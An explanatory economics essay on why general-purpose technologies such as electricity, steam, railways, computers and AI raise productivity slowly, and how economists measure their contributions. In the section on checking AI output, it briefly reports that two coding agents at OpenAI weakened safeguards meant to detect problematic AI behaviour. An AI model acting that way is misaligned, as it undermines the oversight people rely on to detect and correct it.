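| 4 | 10.5 | 0 | 10.5 | 105 | 100 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 0 | 10.5 | 105 | 100 |

Measured TFP drops by 10% and then rises by 17% over three years, although the firm's efficiency never changes. It ends 5% too high because the statistics count the intangible capital's output as efficiency. If a tenth of that capital wore out each year, the firm would have to spend $0.25 million a year to replace it, and measured TFP would settle at 102.5. Measured TFP growth would then be correct, even though the replacement spending would still not be counted as investment.

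The firm's total output never falls in the J-curve example, but in Helpman and Trajtenberg's model output falls even when the accounts are complete. The two mechanisms can operate together. If statisticians ignored the developers' work in the earlier example, they would record a 10% fall in output, half of it real and half due to the unrecorded investment.

### Estimates for hardware, software and research

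Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't observe the missing investment directly, so they inferred it from share prices. The 2018 version of *The Productivity J-Curve* models a firm's market value as the sum of its assets, each multiplied by the value investors place on one unit. Suppose firms with an extra $1 of computers are worth $3 more. The computers themselves account for $1, and the method attributes the other $2 to the training and redesigned work that came with them and to the cost of installing new equipment quickly.

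Using this approach, they estimate that counting the intangible capital connected with computer hardware and software would put American TFP 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. In the 2018 version, they found substantial and continuing effects from software, and smaller ones from hardware. The 15.9% correction doesn't include research and development, which they also studied. Research spending can be large and still cause little error in measured growth if it rises steadily, because the error depends on how fast the missing investment grows relative to other output.

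The 15.9% is a gap in the level of TFP that built up over many years, so by 2017 any later overestimates of growth had not made up for the earlier underestimates. The figure depends heavily on share prices. The model assumes a competitive firm and accurate market values, but investors also pay more for companies with monopoly profits and are sometimes too optimistic. If half of the $2 premium came from such causes, the method would estimate twice the true amount of intangible capital.

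### Invention, wide use and measured gains

The length of the delay depends on which dates are compared. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimate that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, with shorter lags for newer technologies. The World Intellectual Property Organization's *How do new technologies diffuse*, which covers 31 technologies and 139 countries, puts the average at 41 years and also finds that lags have declined.

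These adoption lags measure how long a technology took to reach a country, not how long it took to become common there or raise productivity. Comin and Mestieri point out in *Technology Diffusion* (2013) that traditional measures count a company as an adopter whether one worker uses the technology or all of them do. They also describe a way to compare how intensively countries use a technology. For example, Uruguay produced as much electricity per person in 1990 as the United States had in 1949, a lag of 41 years. Spain's lag in personal computers was 13 years in 2002.

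A technology can arrive in an economy without being used intensively, so *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) estimates arrival and intensity of use separately for 25 technologies. In the World Intellectual Property Organization's study, developing economies used technologies only 53% as intensively as advanced economies did, so faster arrival does not guarantee a quick gain in productivity.

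Jovanovic and Rousseau date the start of a technological era to the year the technology reached a 1% share in the median industry. For electricity they measured its share of factory horsepower, and for computers the share of computer equipment and software in the capital stock. The table lists their dates with other American milestones.

| Milestone | Electricity | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Early working form | Practical dynamo, 1867 | ENIAC, 1945 |
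| 1% in the median industry | 1894 | 1971 |
| Wide use | 53% of factory power capacity in 1919 | Personal computers in the 1980s |
| Faster productivity growth | 1920s | 1995–2004 |

For both technologies, about 50 years passed between the early working form and faster growth, and about 25 between the 1% mark and faster growth. But two cases are too few to establish a rule, and the dates depend on which events are chosen. Jovanovic and Rousseau acknowledge, for example, that Edison's central power station in New York opened in 1882 and that a mainframe computer predicted the winner of the 1952 presidential election. National dates also hide earlier local gains, such as those in industries that used a lot of power and were near hydroelectric plants.

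Electricity spread faster and more evenly across industries than computers did, but computers improved much more. Relative to consumer prices, electricity became about ten times cheaper over the twentieth century, while computing became about 10,000 times cheaper between 1960 and the end of the century. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that patenting and stock market listings of new companies surged in both the electricity and computer eras. Productivity also grew more slowly in both eras than in the decades before them, they found, especially in the computer era.

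### Slumps and slow growth in the record

Output per hour grew slowly in both eras, and neither had a long fall in output like the one in the simplified model. Helpman and Trajtenberg's model allows for slow growth as well as decline, and other improvements could have offset a slump. But this flexibility makes the model harder to refute.

The timing fits the model less well. Jovanovic and Rousseau date the start of the information technology era to 1971, but they also report that productivity growth began to decline more than a decade earlier. An earlier starting date would fit the decline better, but firms in the 1960s had few computers to reorganise around. The record for electricity is also unclear. Jovanovic and Rousseau write in their introduction that productivity growth fell as electrification arrived in the 1890s, but later write that productivity was high early in the era and fell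 as the technology matured. Only the first description matches the model. The 1890s also brought a financial panic and a severe depression, which could have lowered productivity even without electrification.

The diversion of workers to uncounted development is also unlikely to explain the whole slowdown, because it would have taken too many workers. Output per hour grew 1.5% a year from 1974 to 1994, down from 2.7% earlier, which left it 21% lower than it would have been at the earlier rate. If the diversion were the only cause, the share of the workforce doing such development would have had to rise by about 21 percentage points. Computer hardware was only about 1.4% of GDP even in 1997, so firms would have needed to invest about $15 in uncounted work for every $1 of hardware. They may well have invested several dollars, but $15 is hard to believe for the economy as a whole.

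The J-curve estimates also fall short of explaining the slowdown. If the 15.9% gap had built up evenly from 1971 to 2017, official statistics would have understated TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year, while growth in output per hour slowed by 1.2 points. The gap may have built up unevenly, so missing investment could explain more of the slowdown in some years, but it is unlikely to explain most of it.

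Researchers still disagree about what caused the 1970s slowdown. Jovanovic and Rousseau cite James Bessen, who attributes a large part of it to information technology, and Diego Comin, who argues the opposite. They also cite Paul David's suggestion that by the late 1960s firms had used up a backlog of investment opportunities from the post-war years. Daron Acemoglu has proposed that technology began to favour skilled workers more strongly, which unbalanced research and slowed TFP growth. The oil shocks coincided with the slowdown, but Baqaee and Farhi's estimate of the resulting loss of world output is far too small to account for two decades of slow growth.

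Models of this kind predict that a new technology will reduce the value of old capital and so depress share prices, at least at first. American share prices fell sharply in 1973–74 but not in the early 1890s. Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest that investors may have come to appreciate electricity only gradually. The models also predict higher relative pay for skilled workers, who find it easier to use an unfamiliar technology. The pay gap was wide from 1890 to 1918 and grew rapidly after 1978, which is consistent with this prediction. However, the researchers had to join several different measures of pay to cover the whole period.

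### Why a delay doesn't predict a boom

In 2005, Jovanovic and Rousseau repeated their forecast that American growth in the first half of the twenty-first century would exceed that of the 1950s and 1960s, partly because they thought the computer era resembled electrification, which had also started slowly. But growth in output per hour fell by more than half after 2004. The comparison with electrification predicted the next ten years poorly, though the forecast covers fifty years and could still come true.

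Slow growth is what one would expect from a powerful technology whose partners are missing, but also from a technology with small effects. Suppose an observer thinks that a new technology is equally likely to have large or small effects. Suppose too that 90% of technologies with large effects show no gains in their first 20 years, and that those with small effects never show any. After 20 years without gains, the chance that this technology has large effects is

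0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 47%

The delay has made a boom slightly less likely. If only 20% of technologies with large effects would still show nothing after 50 years, the chance of a boom at that point would be 17%.

History can make a productivity boom seem more likely than it is because economists mostly study technologies that succeeded. Electricity and computers are famous partly because productivity eventually rose. Economists rarely compare them with promising technologies that faded or that, like lasers, spread without much effect on national productivity.

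Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge rival explanations for the slow growth of the 2010s. Robert Gordon doubts that recent technologies are as powerful as their supporters believe, and Lawrence Summers argues that the economy is in a long stagnation. Statistics may also miss the benefits of digital goods, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite work by Syverson showing that this error is probably too small to explain the slowdown. *The coming productivity growth* (2021) describes a bet between Brynjolfsson and Gordon, which Brynjolfsson wins if American private nonfarm business productivity grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. The outcome won't establish why productivity grew at the rate it did.

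Surveys could help show whether a boom is on its way by recording how many hours employees move from ordinary production to training, new processes and complementary inventions. If it is, those hours should be large and growing. Adding the value of this intangible investment back to output would also help separate the two mechanisms. If the slump disappeared, it would be a measurement problem, whereas a remaining fall would support Helpman and Trajtenberg's model.

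Heavy spending alone does not prove that a boom is coming, because some of the investment may be worthless. Suppose the firm in the J-curve example had spent the same amounts on a redesign that failed. Its measured TFP would have been 90 in the first year, as in the successful case, and 90 instead of 92 in the second. The difference would have become clear only later, with TFP at 100 instead of 105 in the fourth year.

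The most useful evidence would therefore come from the earliest adopters, once they had finished most of their investment. If the technology is powerful, their productivity should rise compared with similar firms that haven't adopted it, and most where the partners are in place. The firms whose returns on computers grew over five to seven years showed part of this pattern. If the technology has small effects, early adopters should be no more productive than the others, however long they have used it. Researchers would also have to check that the early adopters were not already improving faster, and that their gains did not come from their competitors' losses.

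## Measuring what a technology and its partners contributed

Even when a technology has clearly raised output, it is hard to say how much of the gain to credit to it. Nobody can observe the United States of 1890 without railways, so every estimate depends on assumptions about what people would have done instead. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023) studied five general-purpose technologies in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*. They usually lacked a suitable base case for comparison, and complementary developments had influenced the outcome for all five. Economic historians have still produced estimates, mainly using social savings, market access and growth accounting. For American railways in 1890, these range from under 3% of GDP to 27%.

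### Social savings

The social saving from a technology is the extra cost society would have borne in a given year by doing the same work without it. For rail freight,

Social saving = freight carried × (cost by other means − cost by rail)

Fishlow's *Productivity and Technological Change in the Railroad Sector, 1840–1910* (1966) puts American rail freight in 1890 at 80 billion ton-miles (one ton moved one mile), at an average rate of 0.92 cents per ton-mile. If boats and wagons had cost one cent more per ton-mile than rail, the social saving from railroads would have been $800 million.

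Robert Fogel made the method famous in 1964 with a book on railways and American growth. He allowed for the rivers and wagons people could have used without railways, and the canals they could have built. He calculated that the loss would have been only 2.7% of output in 1890. Much of it came from farmland that he assumed people would have abandoned because it was too far from water. His result supports Fishlow's view that the economist Joseph Schumpeter exaggerated when he suggested that American economic history in the later nineteenth century could be written solely in terms of railways.

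The method's main weakness is that it holds the amount of freight fixed. By Fishlow's figures, the average rate fell from 4.05 cents per ton-mile in 1849 to 0.92 cents in 1890, while freight grew from 0.35 billion ton-miles to 80 billion. Settlement and new track explain much of that growth, but shippers would certainly have sent less at higher rates.

In a perfectly competitive economy, the social saving is an upper limit on the loss from doing without a technology, because it assumes people would buy just as much at the higher price. Suppose a railway carries 100 tons at $1 a ton, and wagons would charge $3. Sending all 100 tons by wagon would cost $200 more, so the social saving is $200. But at $3, shippers might send only 60 tons. They would pay $120 more for those and lose perhaps $40 by not sending the other 40, some of which were barely worth sending even at $1. The true loss would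 be $160.

The limit fails if cheap transport brings gains that shippers don't take into account. Paul David made this kind of objection in 1969, arguing that Fogel had ignored possible increasing returns to scale. If a larger market lets factories produce more cheaply, losing the railway costs more than the extra freight bill.

### Market access

Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, measured what railways were worth to farmers without fixing the amount of freight. They mapped railways and waterways, found the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties, and calculated how easily each county could reach the rest of the country. A county's market access is approximately

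the sum, over all other counties, of population ÷ (cost of delivering goods there)^θ

The number θ determines how quickly trade shrinks as the cost of delivering goods rises. If θ were 2, halving the delivery cost to a city would quadruple what that city adds to the county's market access.

Measuring market access helps with a common problem in studies of infrastructure. Companies may have built railways in places that were about to grow anyway, so growth near a new line is weak evidence that the line caused it. But a new line also improves market access for counties hundreds of miles away, which had no influence on where it was built.

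Donaldson and Hornbeck found that a 1% increase in market access raised the value of a county's farmland by about 1.1%. They then calculated how far market access would have fallen in 1890 without railways. In their 2013 draft, they estimated that this fall would have reduced the total value of farmland by 64%. More canals would have prevented only 13% of that loss, and better country roads 20%. The 2016 version of *Railroads and American Economic Growth* puts the loss at 60%.

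A 60% fall in the value of farmland is a much smaller loss relative to GDP, because land value is a capital sum and GDP is measured per year. At 8% interest, a farm that loses $100 in value loses about $8 a year in income, and farmland provided only part of the nation's income. Donaldson and Hornbeck's estimate of the loss is 3.2% of output, close to Fogel's 2.7%.

Land values reflect the whole gain from a railway only if all of it goes to landowners. Competition can cause this, because farmers bid up the price of land near the railway until the advantage of being there disappears. But if factories and their customers keep some of the gain, farmland prices will not reflect that part.

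### Why a later estimate was so much larger

Hornbeck and Rotemberg (*Growth Off the Rails*, 2024) applied the market-access method to manufacturing. They measured a county's productivity as its factories' revenue minus their spending on materials, labour and capital. From 1860 to 1880, a one-standard-deviation larger increase in market access (a typical difference between counties) raised a county's productivity by 20%.

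The average county's factories spent about 80 cents for each dollar of revenue. Hornbeck and Rotemberg attribute the gap to distortions such as monopoly pricing and difficulty in borrowing, which kept factories inefficiently small. If better market access led such a factory to sell $100 more, its costs rose by about $80 and the country gained $20, even if the factory was no better at turning inputs into output. Fogel assumed a perfectly competitive economy, as did Donaldson and Hornbeck. In that economy, the factory's costs would have risen by the full $100, and cheaper transport would have been the only gain.

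This is also why the social saving is no longer an upper limit. In the freight example, suppose the 40 tons that shippers stopped sending had supported production worth $80 more than it cost, a gain that shippers ignored. The true loss would then be $240, more than the social saving of $200.

In one of their two estimates for 1890, Hornbeck and Rotemberg assume the population stays the same size and calculate that removing the railways would lower national productivity by 5.5%. This counts only the shift of production between counties, so they add Fogel's 2.7% for transport costs. The total of 8.2% is about three times Fogel's figure.

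The loss rises to 27% if the population can shrink. The United States had received many immigrants during the century, and this version assumes that without railways the population would have been small enough to leave workers as well off as they actually were. A smaller workforce makes and uses fewer goods, and the country loses the surplus on the goods it no longer makes. In Hornbeck's 2025 lecture *Amplified Gains from Transportation*, the loss is still 24% if the country has the canals that might have replaced the railways.

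The estimate of 27% is larger than Fogel's mainly because it assumes that extra workers and materials produced more than they cost, and that railways brought more of both into the economy. The manufacturing data support the first assumption well, but only if they include all costs. If the census missed some, such as selling expenses, the gap between revenue and cost was smaller than the data show. The model also uses gaps measured in manufacturing to estimate a loss for the whole economy.

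The assumption about population changes what the figure means. People who never moved to the United States would have worked somewhere else, so the loss to the world would have been smaller than the loss to the United States. The 8.2% figure is the better guide to what railways did for a fixed group of people, while the 27% figure describes how much smaller the American economy might have been without railways.

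### Growth accounting for steam

Growth accounting starts from actual growth rather than from an imagined economy without the technology. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) used it to measure how much steam added to British labour productivity growth. He counted the contributions of more steam equipment per worker and of lower costs of producing steam power or rail transport.

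His calculation for stationary engines between 1870 and 1910 shows how this works.

1. Steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year, and the engines earned 2.2% of national income. More equipment therefore added about 0.09 percentage points a year (3.9% × 2.2%).
2. The yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.90 to £4.00 in constant prices. On 9.66 million horsepower, that saved £37.7 million, or 1.84% of GDP.
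3. Spread over 40 years, that saving added about 0.05 points a year, for a total of 0.14.

The social saving in the second step compares new engines with old ones, rather than steam with no steam. The table gives Crafts's results in percentage points of labour productivity growth a year.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
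| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam contributed almost nothing during the classic industrial revolution because Britain had so little of it. In 1830, sixty years after Watt's patent, steam engines supplied only about 160,000 horsepower in total, the same as water. Early low-pressure engines burned too much coal to be worthwhile for many users. Steam's contribution peaked about a century after the patent, once high-pressure engines and railways had spread.

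The exact shape of the peak in steam's contribution is less certain. *Growth Accounting in Economic History* (Crafts and Woltjer, 2021) puts the contribution at 0.30 percentage points a year in 1830–1870 and 0.31 in 1870–1910, so there is no clear decline after 1870. Either way, the contribution was substantial but not dominant, since British labour productivity grew by about 1.1% a year between 1830 and 1860.

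Crafts warns that these figures don't show how much faster productivity grew because of steam. Without steam engines, mill owners would have spent some of the money on water wheels, so steam's true effect could be smaller than its recorded contribution. It could also be larger if steam made other investments worthwhile. Railway capital per worker grew by 22.8% a year between 1830 and 1850, and nobody knows how much of that money would have been put to equally good use elsewhere.

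Steam's recorded contribution also leaves out any gain from reorganising factories around better engines. That gain is counted as other total factor productivity (TFP) growth, like the gain from the bakery's new layout. Crafts thinks such effects were negligible before 1850, because canals had already allowed Birmingham and Manchester to grow and inventors had developed the main textile machines for other sources of power. He thinks the effects were probably larger after 1850, when smoother and more efficient engines encouraged bigger factories, but he doesn't measure them.

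### Electricity and the combustion engine

ITIF, an American think tank that studies technology policy, says that electricity and the internal combustion engine together accounted for 30% of US productivity growth from 1899 to 1941. The dates and the figure match a growth-accounting study, *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017), which attributes 7% of total factor productivity growth to electricity and 24% to the combustion engine.

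Bakker and colleagues multiplied each industry's TFP growth by its share of the economy, then assigned whole industries to a technology. They did not measure the effect of either technology everywhere people used it. The table shows the five industries that account for the 30%.

| Industry | Technology credited | Points of TFP growth a year | Share of all TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric utilities | Electricity | 0.073 | 6% |
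| Electric machinery | Electricity | 0.016 | 1% |
| Transport equipment | Combustion engine | 0.078 | 6% |
| Local transit | Combustion engine | 0.018 | 1% |
| Wholesale and retail trade | Combustion engine | 0.221 | 17% |

More than half of the total comes from wholesale and retail trade. Trucks and cars helped shops and warehouses, but so did larger stores and better communications. Bakker and colleagues note that people would not usually consider this industry central to the period's technological change, and they also report results without it, which lowers the 30% to about 14%. Local transit is another doubtful case, because many of its passengers rode electric streetcars.

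The method also leaves out gains in industries that used the technologies. If a cotton mill became more productive by installing electric motors, or a farm by replacing horses with a tractor, the gain counts towards textiles or farming. The study covers 38 industries, which produced about 78% of private output, but credits the gains of only five to these two technologies. ITIF considers 30% a likely underestimate, but is wrong to say that the study analysed only a narrow selection of industries. The omitted gains could make 30% too low, although including all trade could make it too high.

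The percentage also refers to TFP growth, which averaged 1.29% a year, not to labour productivity growth. Labour productivity grew by 2.16% a year, and the same five industries account for about 19% of that growth.

Bakker and colleagues compared 19 manufacturing industries in the 1920s to look for gains in factories that used electricity. If an industry's electric motor power per hour of work grew one percentage point faster, its TFP growth accelerated by 0.19 points more on average. Including this effect, electricity contributed 0.23 points of the economy's 1.63% annual TFP growth in the 1920s, or 14%. They advise caution because the result comes from few industries and they found no such relationship for the 1930s. Industries that bought more motors may also have reorganised more, so the estimate may combine both effects.

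### Dividing the railways' gains

The same problem arises within a single industry. Fishlow tried to explain the growth of railway productivity by estimating the contributions of steel rails, automatic couplers for joining cars, power brakes, and better locomotives and cars. He wanted to connect measures of productivity for a whole industry with studies of single inventions, which had been separate kinds of research.

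Fishlow first needed a reliable estimate of the total growth in total factor productivity (TFP) before he could divide it up. Railway output, including both passengers and freight, grew almost seventeenfold between 1870 and 1910, but TFP growth also depends on how much labour, capital and fuel the railways used. Fishlow found that an existing series badly understated the growth of railway capital. It rose by 167% over those years, while the length of the network grew by about 400% and the stock of equipment by even more. If capital has a weight of 30% and actually grew as fast as the network, the faulty series would overstate TFP growth by about half a percentage point a year.

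Even with an accurate total, the separate contributions are hard to define because the improvements depended on each other. Heavy locomotives wore out iron rails quickly, so they were worth more on steel. They could also pull longer trains, which were dangerous without brakes that worked on every car. The saving from a heavy locomotive was therefore much larger on a line that already had steel rails and power brakes. Measuring the saving from each improvement with all the others in place, then adding up the results, would count some of the gain more than once.

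### The gain that belongs to the pair

An example with two inputs, A and B, and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 shows how large this problem can be. Output is Y = 2AB/(A + B), and both inputs start at 1.

| Change | Effect on output |
|---|---|
| Raise A from 1 to 10, leaving B at 1 | +0.82 |
| Raise B from 1 to 10, leaving A at 1 | +0.82 |
| Raise both from 1 to 10 | +9 |
| With both at 10, return A to 1 | −8.18 |
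| With both at 10, return B to 1 | −8.18 |

Raising each input alone gives gains that add up to 1.64. The remaining 7.36 of the total gain of 9 appears only when both inputs improve, so it belongs to the pair. Measuring A's contribution by removing A at the end credits A with the whole 7.36 on top of its gain alone, and doing the same for B credits B with the 7.36 as well. The two contributions add up to 16.36, although output rose by only 9. Each calculation is correct on its own, but adding them counts the 7.36 twice.

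The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is one way to make the shares add up. It is the average of what an input adds across every order in which the inputs could have improved. Here A adds 0.82 if it improves first and 8.18 if it improves second, an average of 4.5. B also gets 4.5, so the two shares add up to 9.

The equal split is a convention for sharing the credit, and no measurement of output could show that it is right and another division wrong. The credit a technology receives also depends on how people separate it from its partners and count the inputs, which is partly a matter of choice. Suppose B improves only if two other things are present, such as a new factory building and engineers to plan it. If these count as separate inputs, A's share falls from 4.5 to 3.27, although nothing about A or total output has changed.

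Growth accounting divides credit according to the order in which a technology and its partners improve. If A and B improve together at the same rate, each gets half. But if A reaches 10 before B starts to improve, A gets only 26% of the growth (measured in logarithms) and B gets 74%. In an electrified factory, growth accounting may therefore credit most of the growth to the later reorganisation and little to the motors, because the motors came first.

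### What the historical estimates hold fixed

The historical estimates differ partly because they treat the partners differently.

| Estimate | What it changes | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Fogel, 2.7% | Removes railways | The amount of freight |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 5.5% | Removes railways and moves production between counties | Total population |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 27% | Removes railways and reduces the population | Workers' standard of living |
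| Track saved by the telegraph, $957 million | Removes the telegraph | Railway traffic |
| Crafts on steam; Bakker and colleagues on electricity and engines | Removes nothing | Nothing, since the technology and its partners both changed |

Fogel's estimate and Hornbeck and Rotemberg's lower one are like returning A to 1 while leaving B at 10, because they remove the railways of 1890 but keep many of the things that had developed around them. Donaldson and Hornbeck's estimate also removes only the railways, but it allows trade to adjust. The 27% estimate changes both the railways and a partner, the workforce, so it is closer to returning both A and B to 1.

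None of these estimates measures what railways would have contributed without the telegraph. Freight costs in 1890 already reflected dispatching by telegraph, so removing the railways also removes the gain from dispatching. The estimate of the track saved by the telegraph removes only the telegraph, but it includes the same gain. Adding it to a railway estimate would count that gain twice, the same mistake that turned a gain of 9 into 16.36.

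Studies of individual factories can also mix the effect of a technology with that of its partner. The 10% gain in labour productivity that Damron found at electrified cotton mills, for example, probably includes the effect of rearranging the machines. Even with data on mills that had made only one of the two changes, he could have measured the joint gain but not determined how to divide it between them.

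## Artificial intelligence and the partners it may need

By late 2026 artificial intelligence (AI) could solve famous open problems in mathematics and complete some research tasks that would take a person several hours. Its measured effect on national productivity was still small, partly because firms used AI for very little of their work. The national figures therefore can't yet show whether AI lacks partners. Better evidence comes from chip prices, the firms that use AI most, and the time people spend checking its results.

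### The record in late 2026

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the American evidence for the Federal Reserve Board, doing most of their analysis in June. They think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects on productivity. As examples of what it can do, they cite the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem (a prize question about the equations of fluid flow) and coding tools that speed up AI research.

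So far, researchers have found mainly a boom in data-centre investment and rapid growth in users. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and its effects on jobs are small and mixed. Productivity growth has risen in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI, the kind that produces text, code and images.

Estimates of how many people and firms use AI depend on the question asked. *Tracking AI’s Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports use by individuals. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) and *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) cite surveys of firms.

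| American users of AI | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People using generative AI, August 2025 | 55% | Rubinton and Patro |
| Workers using generative AI, August 2025 | 37% | Rubinton and Patro |
| Firms using AI, late 2025 | 18% | Korinek and colleagues |
| Firms using AI, weighted by employment, late 2025 | 32% | Korinek and colleagues |
| Firms using AI in any business function | 17% | Castellacci |
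| Firms using AI to produce goods or services | 7% | Castellacci |

Even firms that use AI use it for few tasks. Korinek and colleagues, in a paper from a research institute at the AI company Anthropic, estimate that by mid-2026 AI could help with about 14% of American work, weighted by wages. They assume that people used it in 10% of those cases, so AI took part in about 1.4% of all work.

Suppose AI made people 35 to 57% more productive, the range Korinek and colleagues assume, in that 1.4% of work. Labour earns about 60% of national income, so total factor productivity (TFP) would be only 0.25 to 0.4% higher than without AI. Spread over the roughly two years since 2024, that gain is too small to distinguish from normal fluctuations in the statistics.

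Other recent figures are consistent with a small effect. In a July note, the Federal Reserve (2026) reported that financial markets respond strongly to news about AI, but that data on output and jobs show few signs of a broad transformation. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) found no difference in job creation or job losses between industries with more and less exposure to language models, using data up to the first quarter of 2026. Their theory predicts this result if AI spreads gradually, but they acknowledge that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on payrolls.

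Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, are more positive. In their baseline model, AI raises productivity and saves inputs. But they had to estimate its effect indirectly because the American national accounts have no separate entry for AI.

The national accounts record spending on data centres, which raises GDP whether or not AI makes its users more productive. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) traces AI through these accounts and stresses the role of data centres. GDP rises by less than the amount spent because it excludes imports. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on imported chips, GDP rises by only $40 million.

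The five biggest operators of data centres invested about $380 billion in 2025, and Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* summarises a paper with a forecast of $755 billion for 2026. This spending is evidence of what the companies expect from AI, but it doesn't measure what their customers have gained.

### Chips, data centres and electricity

AI needs chips to run on, buildings to house them and electricity to power them. These partners are hard to replace, since a finished data centre produces nothing until it has power.

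Judging by prices, some of the partners AI may need are already scarce. Carollo and colleagues report that memory chips and other goods for data centres have become much more expensive, and that prices may rise further while demand exceeds production capacity. Together with higher software prices, these increases were large enough to raise headline inflation. Builders are responding, and according to S&P Global's *data center investment moves macro needle*, American spending on data-centre construction is almost four times its 2021 level, while spending on other structures has hardly changed.

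Economists disagree about how quickly supply can catch up. Korinek and colleagues assume that the supply of capital responds fairly strongly to AI, because companies can raise money for computing equipment around the world and build it "in a year or two". But economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* argued that power plants, data centres and robot factories take many years to build. Both views could be right about different parts of the same project. If a company can install chips in two years but must wait five for a power supply, it can't use the chips until the fifth year.

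Better software can partly make up for the shortage. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that improved algorithms make AI models three times more efficient each year. At that rate, the same chips and electricity could do nine times as much work of the same kind after two years. Users may respond by giving AI more work, or harder work, so demand for chips may not fall. Still, these efficiency gains make growth in the electricity supply a poor measure of how fast AI's useful output can grow.

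### Firms that reorganise around AI

KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, shows what co-invention with AI can involve. In 2025 it began using an AI assistant that the software company SAP sells to anyone, including KPMG's competitors. The consultants wanted help moving clients from old business software to new versions, so KPMG gave the assistant records of its own earlier projects, including 200,000 pages of internal documentation. Much of the work was deciding which of three million documents were worth including.

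Castellacci reports that coding errors then fell by half and that consultants said they saved about 90 minutes a day. If they did eight hours' work in six and a half, their output per hour rose by 23%. But the time saving is the consultants' own estimate, and without a comparison group it is hard to know how much of either improvement came from the assistant. The example is better evidence of what a firm must add to the assistant, in this case an archive that competitors cannot buy.

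Co-invention is also hard to find in the usual statistics. Castellacci reviewed 44 studies of AI in firms and found that only four recorded what the firms used it for. If a survey records only whether a firm uses AI, KPMG's project counts the same as an employee tidying up emails with a chatbot. This could help explain why estimates of AI's effect on productivity vary so much. In the research Castellacci reviewed, the effects are positive on average but still limited, and users tend to be large, young firms that already rely heavily on digital technology.

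New firms may reorganise work faster than old ones, as new cotton mills did with electricity. Esposito and Zhang found that American companies founded in 1978 or later, during the computer era, provided 42% of payroll jobs by 1998, though many of them would have appeared without computers. They also cite recent studies in which the number of new businesses rose by 10 to 20% in industries where AI can do much of the work of starting a company. However, these studies count applications and registrations, and many registered businesses never hire anyone.

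Esposito and Zhang contrast an established software company that uses AI to answer customers' questions with an entrepreneur who uses it to write a new program. The company already has customers and knows what a good answer looks like, so it can save time almost at once. The entrepreneur gets a working program sooner but must still find out whether anyone wants it. The larger gains from new products may therefore arrive later than the savings in existing ones.

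### Checking what AI produces

The economist Frey (2026) argues in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* that the need to check AI's output is a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided. Computers sped up calculation and the search for information, but a document found online was the same as the library's copy, and a spreadsheet used ordinary arithmetic. AI produces the writing, code or analysis itself and can make mistakes that look convincing, so the person checking it must know enough to find them. The net gain is the time saved in drafting minus the time spent making sure the work is right.

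Esposito and Zhang's model includes the same cost. In it, a firm gives a task to AI only if

cost of computing + cost of review and correction ≤ cost of having a person do it

Suppose a task takes an hour for a person who earns $60 an hour. AI does it for $6 of computing, and the person then spends 20 minutes checking and correcting the result, which costs $20. The total cost falls from $60 to $26. If computing became ten times cheaper, the total would fall only to $20.60. Halving the checking time instead would bring it down to $16. Even if computing were free, the task would still cost $20, so checking limits the gain just as the hour on the coach limits the gain from a faster train.

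Frey compares two studies of AI at work. In customer support, where questions are fairly standard and answers are easy to judge, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14%. Beginners gained much more, and the most experienced workers gained little. AI tools slowed experienced programmers working on their own software projects by about 19% in a randomised trial, largely because the programmers spent time instructing the tools, waiting for them and correcting their output.

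The contrast supports Frey's claim that easily checked work benefits first. However, the second result is a poor guide to the present because the programmers used tools from early 2025, and AI has since become much better at programming.

More capable AI may still need careful supervision, especially when it acts on its own. A mistaken paragraph does no harm if a reader notices it in time, but an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) can delete a database before anyone looks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) mentions that two coding agents at OpenAI weakened safeguards meant to detect problematic AI behaviour. OpenAI's staff also put much more effort into safety research during 2026. The company linked this partly to a security incident in July, so some of the time agents saved may have gone into controlling them.

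Checking was a bottleneck for some earlier digital tools too. Calculation and search largely avoided it, but a bank that rewrote its mainframe software had to make sure the new system worked before trusting it with customers' money. Firms also check human work, as when a senior lawyer reads a junior lawyer's draft, so only the extra checking that AI requires should count against it.

Some checking can also be automated. In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to answer for a court filing containing citations invented by AI, which the opposing lawyers had noticed. A program that looks up each citation in a legal database could catch such errors cheaply, though it wouldn't catch a weak argument based on a real case. Automated checking can go further in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes proof was written so that a computer could check every step. People still have to confirm that the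 theorem states what they intended, but they don't have to follow the whole proof.

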